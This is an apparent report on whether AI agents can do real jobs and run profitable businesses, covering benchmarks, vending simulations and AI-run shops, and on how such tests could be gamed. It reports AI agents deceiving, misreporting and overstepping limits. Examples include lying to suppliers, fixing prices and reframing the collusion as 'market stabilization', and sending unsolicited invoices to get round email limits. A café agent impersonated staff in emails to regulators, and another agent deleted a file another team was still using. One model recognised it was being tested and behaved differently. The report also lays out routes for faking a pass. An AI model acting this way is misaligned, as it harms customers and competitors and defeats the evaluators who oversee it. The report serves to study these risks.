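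At that price, Fable 5 wasn't necessarily cheaper than a freelancer. If it had spent its whole budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, while the client for the median project paid $200. The true cost was lower because most projects didn't use the whole budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the roughly one project in six that was good enough.

AI can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, which approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders approved 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude. A judge that did not open the 3D model would have missed the problem.

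On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. This seems to conflict with the expectation that longer jobs should fail more often because they have more steps that can go wrong. The explanation is probably that human hours are a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. An AI can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it may be unable to test a real-time video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Completing an animation that would take a person 60 hours therefore does not show that an AI can work for 60 hours without losing track of what it is doing.

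### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks drawn from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

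In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch graded AI systems' work by the standards it applies to its staff. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why 65 percent can be worth much less than it sounds. The model ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. An editor who didn't know the set-up might have missed the error and published the finding.

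In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

The same model passed 41 percent of freelance projects but none of Epoch's tasks, and bad luck probably doesn't explain the difference. If the results were independent, an agent with a 41.3 percent chance of passing each of 11 tasks would fail them all only about 0.3 percent of the time.

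Epoch's stricter standard is part of the answer. Epoch counts a task as ready to automate only if the work meets every criterion, so an AI can meet most of the criteria on all the tasks and still pass none of them. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, graders make one overall judgement and forgive flaws that the freelancer's work shares.

The work is also different. The Remote Labor Index measures contractors' work, and many of its projects have a clear end product, such as an animation or a logo. At Epoch, the models did best on similarly well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or decide which result mattered. The contractor result fits this pattern, because an organisation usually tells a contractor what it wants and checks the finished work, while it relies on an employee to notice when the instructions were wrong.

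The choice of tasks also lowers Epoch's score. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a tester removes every task that AI can do well, the pass rate will stay near zero however good AI becomes. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, but they then kept the same 240 projects, so the score could rise.

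Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work. Its results may say little about whether an AI could process insurance claims.

### From finishing projects to holding a job

These tests leave out much of what a job involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that consist mainly of open-ended contractor roles, as well as work that requires a team or conversations with the client. Their standard instructions to the agent include "Do not ask any questions." This restriction makes the results easier to compare, but a good employee will often respond to a vague request by first asking what it means.

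The instructions don't change halfway through either, so the agent never has to deal with a shift in priorities. An accounts clerk might spend Monday on invoices, then learn on Tuesday that an auditor is coming and the invoices can wait. To handle this well, the clerk has to know what matters most to the company and which colleagues to warn about the delay.

The AI system being tested also doesn't have to deal with the later effects of its mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that a grader can't assess immediately, such as improving a website's position in search results, which may take months to show an effect. Responsibility matters most in this kind of work, because workers may have to notice and fix bad decisions they made months earlier.

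AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is closer to real office work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects, built by industry experts, that each last several weeks and together contain 91 tasks. The material includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 3 percent of tasks. The stronger models passed about 55 percent of the checks that needed only the instructions and about 40 percent of those that needed five or more files. By November, according to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 met 66 percent of the criteria on an updated version of the benchmark.

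However, the models start each AA-Briefcase task afresh, without the work they did in earlier weeks, so none of them works continuously through the weeks-long project. A model that makes a bad assumption in week one doesn't have to build on it in week four, but it also can't use anything it learned.

Today's AI systems are particularly weak at learning on the job. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models improved with experience in an experiment where they repeatedly played a complex board game. An employer would probably not keep a new employee who was no better after three months. Newer models may do better, and an employer could partly compensate by writing down what the agent should remember.

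These results don't prove that AI could not hold a job. The researchers excluded conversations and teamwork largely because these are hard to standardise, so the exclusion is not evidence that AI is bad at them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on ambiguous engineering problems for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without training specifically for the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. That is plausible for an AI that scores close to 100 percent on a very broad test, but much less convincing for one that scores 41 percent on a test that leaves out colleagues and clients.

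Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores would change jobs without eliminating them, because people would spend more time delegating and checking work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho predicted when AI would do several of his tasks well enough for him to use the results. He did not expect to lose his job by early 2029.

Tests based on projects are more relevant to misuse by people than to an AI acting alone. Someone who wants to use an AI to write malware can treat the work as a project, with a clear brief and a person to check the result. An AI trying to stay outside human control would need the skills needed for a job, such as keeping a goal in mind for weeks and reacting when circumstances change.

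### How close are these results to Mann's threshold?

Benjamin Mann's economic Turing test requires AI to pass for a human hire in half of all jobs, weighted by the money paid for them. None of the benchmark scores is a share of jobs under any weighting:

| Test | Best score | What the score is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | About 40% (February 2025) | Money attached to one company's software jobs |
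| GDPval | 74% (February 2026) | Comparisons won or tied, across 44 occupations |
| AA-Briefcase | 3% (June 2026) | Tasks on which the AI met every criterion |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (November 2026) | Freelance projects, regardless of price |
| Epoch AI's own work | 0% (November 2026) | Tasks done to an employee's standard |

GDPval comes closest to wage-bill weighting, since OpenAI considered total pay when it chose the occupations. But each occupation has 30 tasks, so a small occupation affects the score as much as a large one. OpenAI put the combined pay of the 44 occupations at about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so even a perfect score would fall short of Mann's 50 percent. Like an exposure score, the 74 percent figure describes separate tasks, not the share of occupations that AI can do.

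The Remote Labor Index gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one. At launch, Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent. The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. If all categories were equally large and AI could do nothing in the other 41, a score of 41.3 percent would mean AI could do about 15 percent of the work on Upwork. The real share is probably higher, because the missing categories include content writing. Upwork is a market for short contracts, so these figures can't be converted into a share of US jobs or wages.

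For a danger threshold, the share of paid work AI can do matters less than the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP. Their benchmark of 206 tasks concentrates on fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including cybersecurity, biology and AI that improves itself. They chose these fields for commercial reasons, but AI could also do unusual harm in them. Progress at designing engagement rings, a task in the Remote Labor Index, is much less worrying.

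Anthropic considers Fable 5.2 capable enough that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons, so it limits what the model will do in those fields. Yet the model still fails most of the freelance projects. A safety policy that required safeguards only once a model passed half of these projects would not have required any for Fable 5.2.

Mann's test also requires the AI to stay in each job for one to three months, which none of these benchmarks measures. Trials that long are inconvenient because new models replace old ones so quickly. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's results in October, and within four weeks Epoch had published a test of their successors. A three-month trial of the October leaders would have ended in January, when few people would still have been interested in the result.

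The trial would also take 1,000 months of work, or about 83 years, to complete ten two-month placements in each of 50 occupations. Because employers must not know that they have hired an AI, researchers would have to deceive them while it read their confidential files. Researchers could reduce the deception by recruiting employers who agree that some of their remote hires may be AI, without telling them which ones.

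Giving an agent a small business to run is much easier, because it doesn't require an employer who doesn't know the worker is an AI. The agent also has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, such as stock it can't sell.

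## Can today's AI systems run a business at a profit?

In simulations, the best AI systems run a small business very profitably. With real customers they have mostly lost money, although they have opened shops, hired staff and found buyers. The simulations may be too easy, or the real trials may be so hard that most people would lose money in them too.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* puts an agent in charge of a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs gives the agent $500 and charges it $2 a day for the location. The agent has to find wholesalers, order by email, stock the machine from a storeroom and set prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. If the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the simulation ends early.

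The score is the bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a good agent stops reordering near the end of the year.

Andon Labs had operated real vending machines and built some of the problems it encountered into this version. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or advertise one thing and then try to sell the agent another. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close down, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

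A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, so it also tests whether an agent can keep acting sensibly over a long period, which earlier models often could not do. ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* describes an agent that could not stop the daily rental charges and sent the FBI increasingly desperate reports, in capital letters, of a supposed cybercrime.

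Newer models do much better. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all its money, finishing with $35 on average, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, about 31 times the starting sum. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is small compared with the variation between runs. Andon Labs found that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or looking for another supplier.

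GPT-6 Astra's thirtyfold return exceeds the tenfold return that Suleyman's test requires, but it came from a very small business that made about $41 a day. One machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so an agent that started with $100,000 would not end the year with $3 million.

The agents earned much more than they cost to run. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the computing bill for a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. Subtracting the computing bill and the original $500 would leave the owner a profit of about $14,200 from Astra and about $13,800 from Sol.

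Some agents got low prices by lying. Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and told another that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might also believe the lie, or might ask to see an invoice. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra got one and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

A simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index, came only twelfth with $9,628. 新智元 reports that the model identified the task as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model treated it as a possible trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained so weakly that it paid 40 percent more than necessary. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result.

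### Anthropic's office shop

Project Vend gave an agent real, though friendly, customers. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock and set the prices for a small shop in Anthropic's office, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent found suppliers for unusual requests but ran the shop poorly. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, the agent bought a batch of them and sold them at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15 online, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Landymore (2026) adds in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it lied to customers and berated them. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

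Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and given the agent better records of its stock and costs. It also required the agent to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. A second agent acted as chief executive, but this helped less than Anthropic had hoped. The shop expanded to other cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

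This is the best evidence that an AI can run a real shop without losing money. But the shop was in an office of the company that built the AI, and the customers were employees with a professional interest in seeing what the AI would do. The improvement also came partly from people who studied the agent's mistakes and designed procedures to prevent them, which a human shop owner has to do without help.

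### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs then tried businesses that are open to the public. In San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company card and $100,000, the same amount of capital as the AI in Suleyman's test. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the books, candles and games to sell, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras.

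By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported in September that it was still losing money and that its staff were content. Luna was a lenient manager. When one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, it responded with warnings and extra training for months. It had written an attendance policy but forgotten about it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

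Luna relied on humans for more than serving customers. Andon Labs is the legal employer, guarantees everyone's pay and stepped in when Luna lost track of its own decisions. These protections are sensible for the staff, but they make it harder to tell how the shop would have done with Luna alone in charge.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona was good at setting up the business. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), it read the lease, identified the urgent permits and approvals, advertised for baristas, rejected candidates it considered underqualified and hired two people. It also showed some skill at selling. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

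Mona was much worse at routine ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries, including one at 5 a.m. that brought a barista in on his day off. It placed ten orders with another supplier in 48 hours. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. According to Landymore, a member of Andon Labs' team told the Associated Press that Mona loses track of old orders because they drop out of the text the model can process at one time. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

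By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. New cafés have large setup costs, so these figures may make the business look worse than it is. The lease required a $13,000 deposit, which tenants usually get back. If the deposit came out of the budget, it would account for most of the spending.

The café's later results were worse, and a test that ended after two weeks would have missed them. The café earned about 44,000 kronor ($4,659) in its first two weeks, or roughly $330 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. Nine sales would have to average about $37 each to match the early daily revenue. On many days, running the AI model costs at least as much as the café earns, even before the cost of coffee, rent and baristas. Many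 of the early customers probably came just once, to see a café run by an AI.

Mona did well at the one-off work of setting up a business, but management also includes daily tasks such as ordering bread, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu when Mona failed to order it. One of the baristas told the Associated Press that workers were safe and that middle managers should worry, but Mona's record does not really support this yet.

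### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs' contest of late 2026, is the closest anyone has come to running Suleyman's test. As in his proposal, the AI had to think of the product, find customers and make money from them. But each business had only $1,000 and 77 hours, while Suleyman proposed $100,000 and a few months.

The agents could build websites, take card payments and start other agents to help them. They had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that GPT-6.2 Astra requested it 21 times and that Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks which the other models passed to a human. Humans therefore did some of the businesses' work.

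The results below combine Faisal's figures with the losses that Andon Labs lists for each business. Total spending is the revenue plus the losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

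Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that found customers repeatedly. Four builders paid a total of $316 for reports showing that their plans met energy rules, and two people paid $338 for same-day printed funeral programmes. These are good ideas for a new business because the customers are in a hurry and the price is small compared with the cost of a delayed building project or funeral. Fable's other three businesses made a total of five sales, worth about $44.

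Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three but also the least scrupulous. It twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do, and it promised customers things it did not have. Neon's greater independence did not help it much, since its five businesses made one sale in total.

### Why the least active model won

The contest ranks models by average profit, and every business lost money, so GPT-6.2 Astra won by losing the least on average. A model that closed all five businesses on the first morning would have lost nothing and beaten all three contestants. Astra came closest to this, spending only $65 per business on advertising. It calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. It also turned away a customer who wanted to hire a Santa Claus actor, although one was available within the 24-hour limit.

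In a sense Astra was right, since the models that tried harder lost more. But according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra had reached this conclusion more from pessimism than from data. Astra could not have known how the other models' advertising would turn out. It also didn't follow its own strategy consistently, and one of its businesses, Gathered Portrait, lost $254 without making a sale.

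The scoring also treats money spent on learning as wasted. Fable spent about $450 to find out that builders will pay $79 for an energy report. An ordinary entrepreneur would then improve the website, drop the worst advertisements and try to earn the $450 back over the following months. The score after 77 hours includes all of the spending but gives no credit for the knowledge gained, so the ranking favours a model that never tests what people want.

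Safety testers should therefore not treat the ranking as a ranking of ability. Fable was closer than Astra to being able to run a profitable business, but the effort that showed this also made it finish lower. Measuring sales or revenue as well would help, although a model can inflate its revenue by spending heavily on advertising.

### The missing computing bill

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Andon Labs did not publish that cost, and Faisal gives no reason for the omission. There is a reasonable case for leaving it out of the ranking. Developers set the prices of their models and change them often, so a price cut could move a model up the table without any improvement in its judgement. The contest is easier to interpret if it compares only what the models did with the same $1,000.

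However, the omission matters a lot if the question is whether an AI could support itself. The seven agents that Bottleneck Labs ran for 72 hours used about $400 of computing each. If each of the 15 businesses used as much, the total would have been $6,000, more than twice the published losses and about seven times the revenue. This is only a rough estimate, because the models and the work were different.

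Human founders leave out a similar cost. Someone who spends 30 hours on a new online shop and could have earned $20 an hour elsewhere has given up $600, but the shop's accounts rarely include it. An employer choosing between a human and an AI manager needs to know both costs.

### Why is the real world harder?

The most important difference is that the simulation supplies the demand. Its vending machine already stands where people want snacks, and each product has a built-in level of sales. The agent can lose customers by charging too much, but it never has to find them. In the contest, the agents had to think of something strangers wanted and then make those strangers aware of it. Coming up with the idea is a much larger part of running a business than setting prices.

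Finding customers was also expensive. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. An advertisement pays for itself only if

cost per click < share of clicks that lead to a purchase × profit per sale before advertising.

If 1.7 percent of visitors buy a $79 report that costs nothing to produce, each click brings in $1.34 on average. At the typical human rate of about 4 percent, each click brings in $3.16. Fable made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7 percent, which means it got about 650 clicks and spent a total of about $2.60 per click. At that spending per click, a business selling the reports would lose money at Fable's rate but make money at the typical human rate.

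Bad luck probably does not explain the low rate. At a rate of 4 percent, 650 clicks would have led to about 26 sales, and chance alone would very rarely reduce that to 11. With 26 sales of the same average value, Fable would have won the contest but still lost about $12 per business.

Buyers' distrust of new shops may partly explain the low rate, since these sites lacked the reviews and returning customers that most established shops have. An experimenter could test this by placing the same offer on an established business's website and comparing the sales.

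Lack of time does not by itself explain why these businesses failed to make a profit. A company that is three days old has hardly had a chance to recover its costs, but Luna and Mona had months and still did not make a profit, and Mona's sales fell over time. But both had to pay for rent and staff, which an online business can mostly avoid, and both started with models that are now old. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which a current model runs a low-cost online business for a whole year.

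The rule against selling what a chatbot could supply excluded most of the text that a language model can produce at almost no cost. The ban on unsolicited messages removed a cheap way to find clients and left the agents dependent on advertising. But lifting that ban might not have made them profitable, since the Bottleneck Labs agents could email strangers and earned nothing from them.

Finally, forgetfulness does more harm in a real business than in the simulation. *Vending-Bench 2* provides a note-taking system and reminders, and the agent runs one machine with a limited range of products. A café manager must keep track of suppliers, permits, staff and a menu, and people act on whatever the manager says. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists the agents' poor long-term planning and how easily people could manipulate them among the main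 problems in Andon Labs' real businesses.

The simulated and real results rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the vending machine simulation but made nearly all the sales in the real contest. Each model had only five businesses, so another contest could turn out differently. For now, a high score on *Vending-Bench 2* is good evidence that a model can manage stock and negotiate over a long period, but weak evidence that it can start a business.

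### How would people do?

None of these real trials included human competitors, so it is hard to say how badly the AI systems did. If 15 people had each received $1,000 and 77 hours under the same rules, most would probably have lost money too, and the cautious ones who spent nothing would have come first.

Official statistics on new businesses help only a little. In the US, about four in five new establishments are still open after a year and about half after five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But a business can stay open for a long time without making a profit if its owner covers the losses from savings or a loan. The figures also count only businesses with employees, which leaves out most small online shops. And people usually start a business because they have spotted an opportunity or know a trade, whereas each agent had to start five, whether or not it had five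 good ideas.

Even the simulation has almost no human baseline. In 2025, Andon Labs had one person play the original version of *Vending-Bench* for five hours. That person started with $500 and finished with a net worth of $844. Today's best models score far higher on the newer version, but the two versions differ, and one person's result is weak evidence of how a professional vending operator would do.

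A proper human baseline for *Make Me a Million-Bench* would not be very expensive. Andon Labs could recruit 30 people who have sold things online before, give each of them the same tools and $1,000, and start them in the same week as the agents. It would need to pay them and record their hours so that it could report their profit with and without labour costs, just as it could report the models' profit with and without computing costs. Adding a second group with no selling experience would show how much the result depends on skill. Both groups should continue for at least several months, because results from the first fortnight can be misleading, as they were at the café.

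The baseline matters even more for Suleyman's version of the test, because very few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months by selling goods online. Suppose one experienced seller in 100 could do it. An AI better at business than 98 of them would still fail, and a government that relied on the test would conclude that nothing unusual had happened.

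## How could an AI or its developer game such a test?

An AI with no talent for business can pass an economic autonomy test by getting lucky, cheating people or relying on help that its accounts leave out. A capable AI can also hide its ability by losing money on purpose. Most of these problems can be fixed, but the fixes tend to make the test slower, more expensive or more likely to miss a capable system.

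### Passing by luck

An AI could gamble Suleyman's $100,000 at a casino. If the bets were fair, its average wealth would stay at $100,000, however it divided or timed them. If p is the chance that it reaches $1 million and stops, p × $1,000,000 can't be more than $100,000, so p is at most 1 in 10. The AI would get exactly that chance by staking everything on one fair bet that returns ten times the stake. Real casinos take a cut, so its actual chance would be a little lower.

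A developer can improve these odds by repeating the test. The chance of at least one pass in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, or 90 percent for 22 attempts. The developer would need $2.2 million to fund them all, but the bets are fair, so it would get the money back on average. It could then publish the winning run and describe the others as practice runs.

An AI can gamble in ways that look like commerce, which are harder to recognize than a bet on roulette. For example, it could spend the whole $100,000 on stock of a single toy and hope that it becomes a Christmas bestseller.

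Borrowing raises the AI's chance of passing by luck. Suppose a lender lends the AI $400,000 interest-free and can't recover the money if the AI goes bankrupt. The AI can then stake $500,000, and it needs $1.4 million to repay the loan and keep $1 million. Its chance of passing with a fair bet rises from 10 percent to 500,000 ÷ 1,400,000, or 36 percent. If the bet fails, the lender bears most of the loss.

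If the test has no time limit, the AI doesn't need luck. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, objected that a spreadsheet script that studied mutual funds could probably pass Suleyman's test eventually. An index fund that grows by 7 percent a year would take about 34 years to grow tenfold, because 1.07^34 is roughly 10.

A deadline of a few months rules out the index fund. To rule out repeated gambling, the tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and publish the results of all of them. The table compares a pure gambler, which has a 10 percent chance of success per run, with a skilled AI that succeeds 60 percent of the time, over five independent runs.

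| Passes required | Gambler passes the test | Skilled AI passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 41% | 99% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 8% | 91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 68% |

If the test requires three passes in five runs, the gambler almost never succeeds, but the skilled AI fails about a third of the time. Requiring two passes would be better for a danger warning, because missing a capable system is usually worse than investigating a lucky one. Either way, five runs tie up $500,000 and need five times as much supervision as one run.

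The runs also have to be independent. If all five copies of an AI buy the same cryptocurrency, they win or lose together, and the gambler has a 10 percent chance under every rule in the table. The tester should start the runs at different times, assign them different markets and ban transfers between them. Without the ban, ten copies with $100,000 each could make one of them a millionaire by pooling their money.

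Counting passes is safer than averaging the final balances. If one run ends with $1 million and four end with nothing, the average is $200,000, which looks like a business that doubled its money. A tester that publishes an average should also publish the spread. Andon Labs does this for *Vending-Bench 2*, where GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. That margin is too narrow for the average to have come from one lucky run among five failures.

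The remaining problem is gambling within a single run. The simplest rule is to ban borrowing and count only profit from selling goods and services, but the test would then miss an AI that could reliably beat the financial markets, which would be at least as worrying as one that could profit from selling goods. Trading could have its own test, with many more runs because luck plays a larger part.

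### Fake customers and unwanted bills

Bottleneck Labs has run two experiments that show how an agent can look for revenue without finding customers. In one, *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model took over an existing iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. Bot detectors and login errors kept it off most marketing platforms. It then signed up with a user-testing service and set up a $99.50 campaign that gave 50 testers an incentive to pay for the app, in effect paying people to be its customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

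An AI could use this trick on a larger scale to pass Suleyman's test if "make $1 million" meant sales. Suppose it has an accomplice buy its products with its own $100,000, pays 3 percent to the payment company, and repeats this with whatever is left. After 12 rounds it has recorded $1.02 million in sales and has about $69,000 left. Testers can easily prevent this by counting profit instead of sales.

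In the second experiment, which Bottleneck Labs published in September 2026, seven agents ran for 72 hours with $300 each. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers, so the only recorded revenue was $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. Model calls cost $2,800, more than the agents' combined starting capital.

Two of the agents billed strangers $12,431, nearly all of it from the agent running on Qwen 3.8. This agent sold audits of public software projects and had emailed some project owners a free report. When its email services cut it off, it switched to Stripe, a payment company that emails invoices for sellers. The agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided that it was "a legitimate sales action". It seems to have been trying to get around an email limit more than to commit fraud, but anyone who paid would have lost the same amount either way.

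If recipients had paid 5 percent of the $12,350 that Qwen billed, Qwen would have received about $620, more than twice its starting capital, and would have easily won the experiment.

To prevent this, a tester can count a sale only if the buyer has no connection to the seller, ordered the product and received it, and the time for refunds and disputes has passed. The main drawback is delay. Card customers often have around four months to dispute a payment, so a six-month test might take ten months to score. Someone would also have to contact a sample of customers.

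### Price-fixing between agents

An agent can also make money by colluding with its competitors to overcharge real customers. In *Vending-Bench Arena*, a version of Andon Labs' simulation, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Competition should push prices down, but some models have tried to prevent that.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable proposed fixing prices. Opus accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Fable also sent about six times as many messages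 to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its messages were also about coordination.

Fable called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". Telling a model that something is illegal may therefore not be enough to prevent it.

Agents don't always keep these agreements. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which all the agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then charged $2.14 itself for the chance to take most of the customers.

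The tendency to collude can change quickly between models. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 suggested or agreed to price-fixing in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. One model's test result is therefore a poor guide to how the next will make money.

Dishonesty does not reliably lead to a high score. Fable 5 finished behind both of its more restrained competitors in the Arena. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The evidence is too mixed to assume either that cheating explains high scores or that it has no effect on them.

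A tester can prevent collusion by putting each agent in a separate market, but then the tester can't see whether the agents would collude. The tester would learn more by keeping the agents in one market, reading their messages and not counting profits from collusive agreements. This takes a lot of reading and would still miss tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without discussing it.

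### Should a fraudulent pass count?

An AI that makes $1 million by fraud has not shown that it can run a business. Its income would probably stop when enough customers complained, and Suleyman's 2026 wording excludes illegal methods. But a fraudulent pass may be stronger evidence of danger than an honest one, because it shows that the AI can make money and is willing to harm people to do it. If the tester only disqualified the run, a successful fraudster would get the same result as a harmless program that sold nothing.

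It would be better to report honest profit and dishonest gains separately, and to investigate if either is large. The report should also include failed attempts at fraud, but these show willingness more than ability. Sending 50 unwanted invoices takes little skill, and the recipients soon complained.

Nobody can ethically measure how much money an AI could take from real victims. Bottleneck Labs was right to void the Qwen agent's invoices, but it also meant that nobody learned whether the agent could have collected the money. A tester would have to use a simulation or volunteers who have agreed to be targets of attempted fraud. Volunteers who expect a fraud are harder to fool, so the result might understate the danger.

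Separating honest from dishonest profit also requires someone to read the transcripts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This avoids treating a bad memory as dishonesty. Someone who checked only the bank balance would not learn that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, or that Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

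Some misconduct may be particularly hard to find. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect, not what does the most harm. If so, an auditor who looked only for obvious crimes would find nothing wrong.

### How much do cheating rates differ?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model is tested on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that had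 to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

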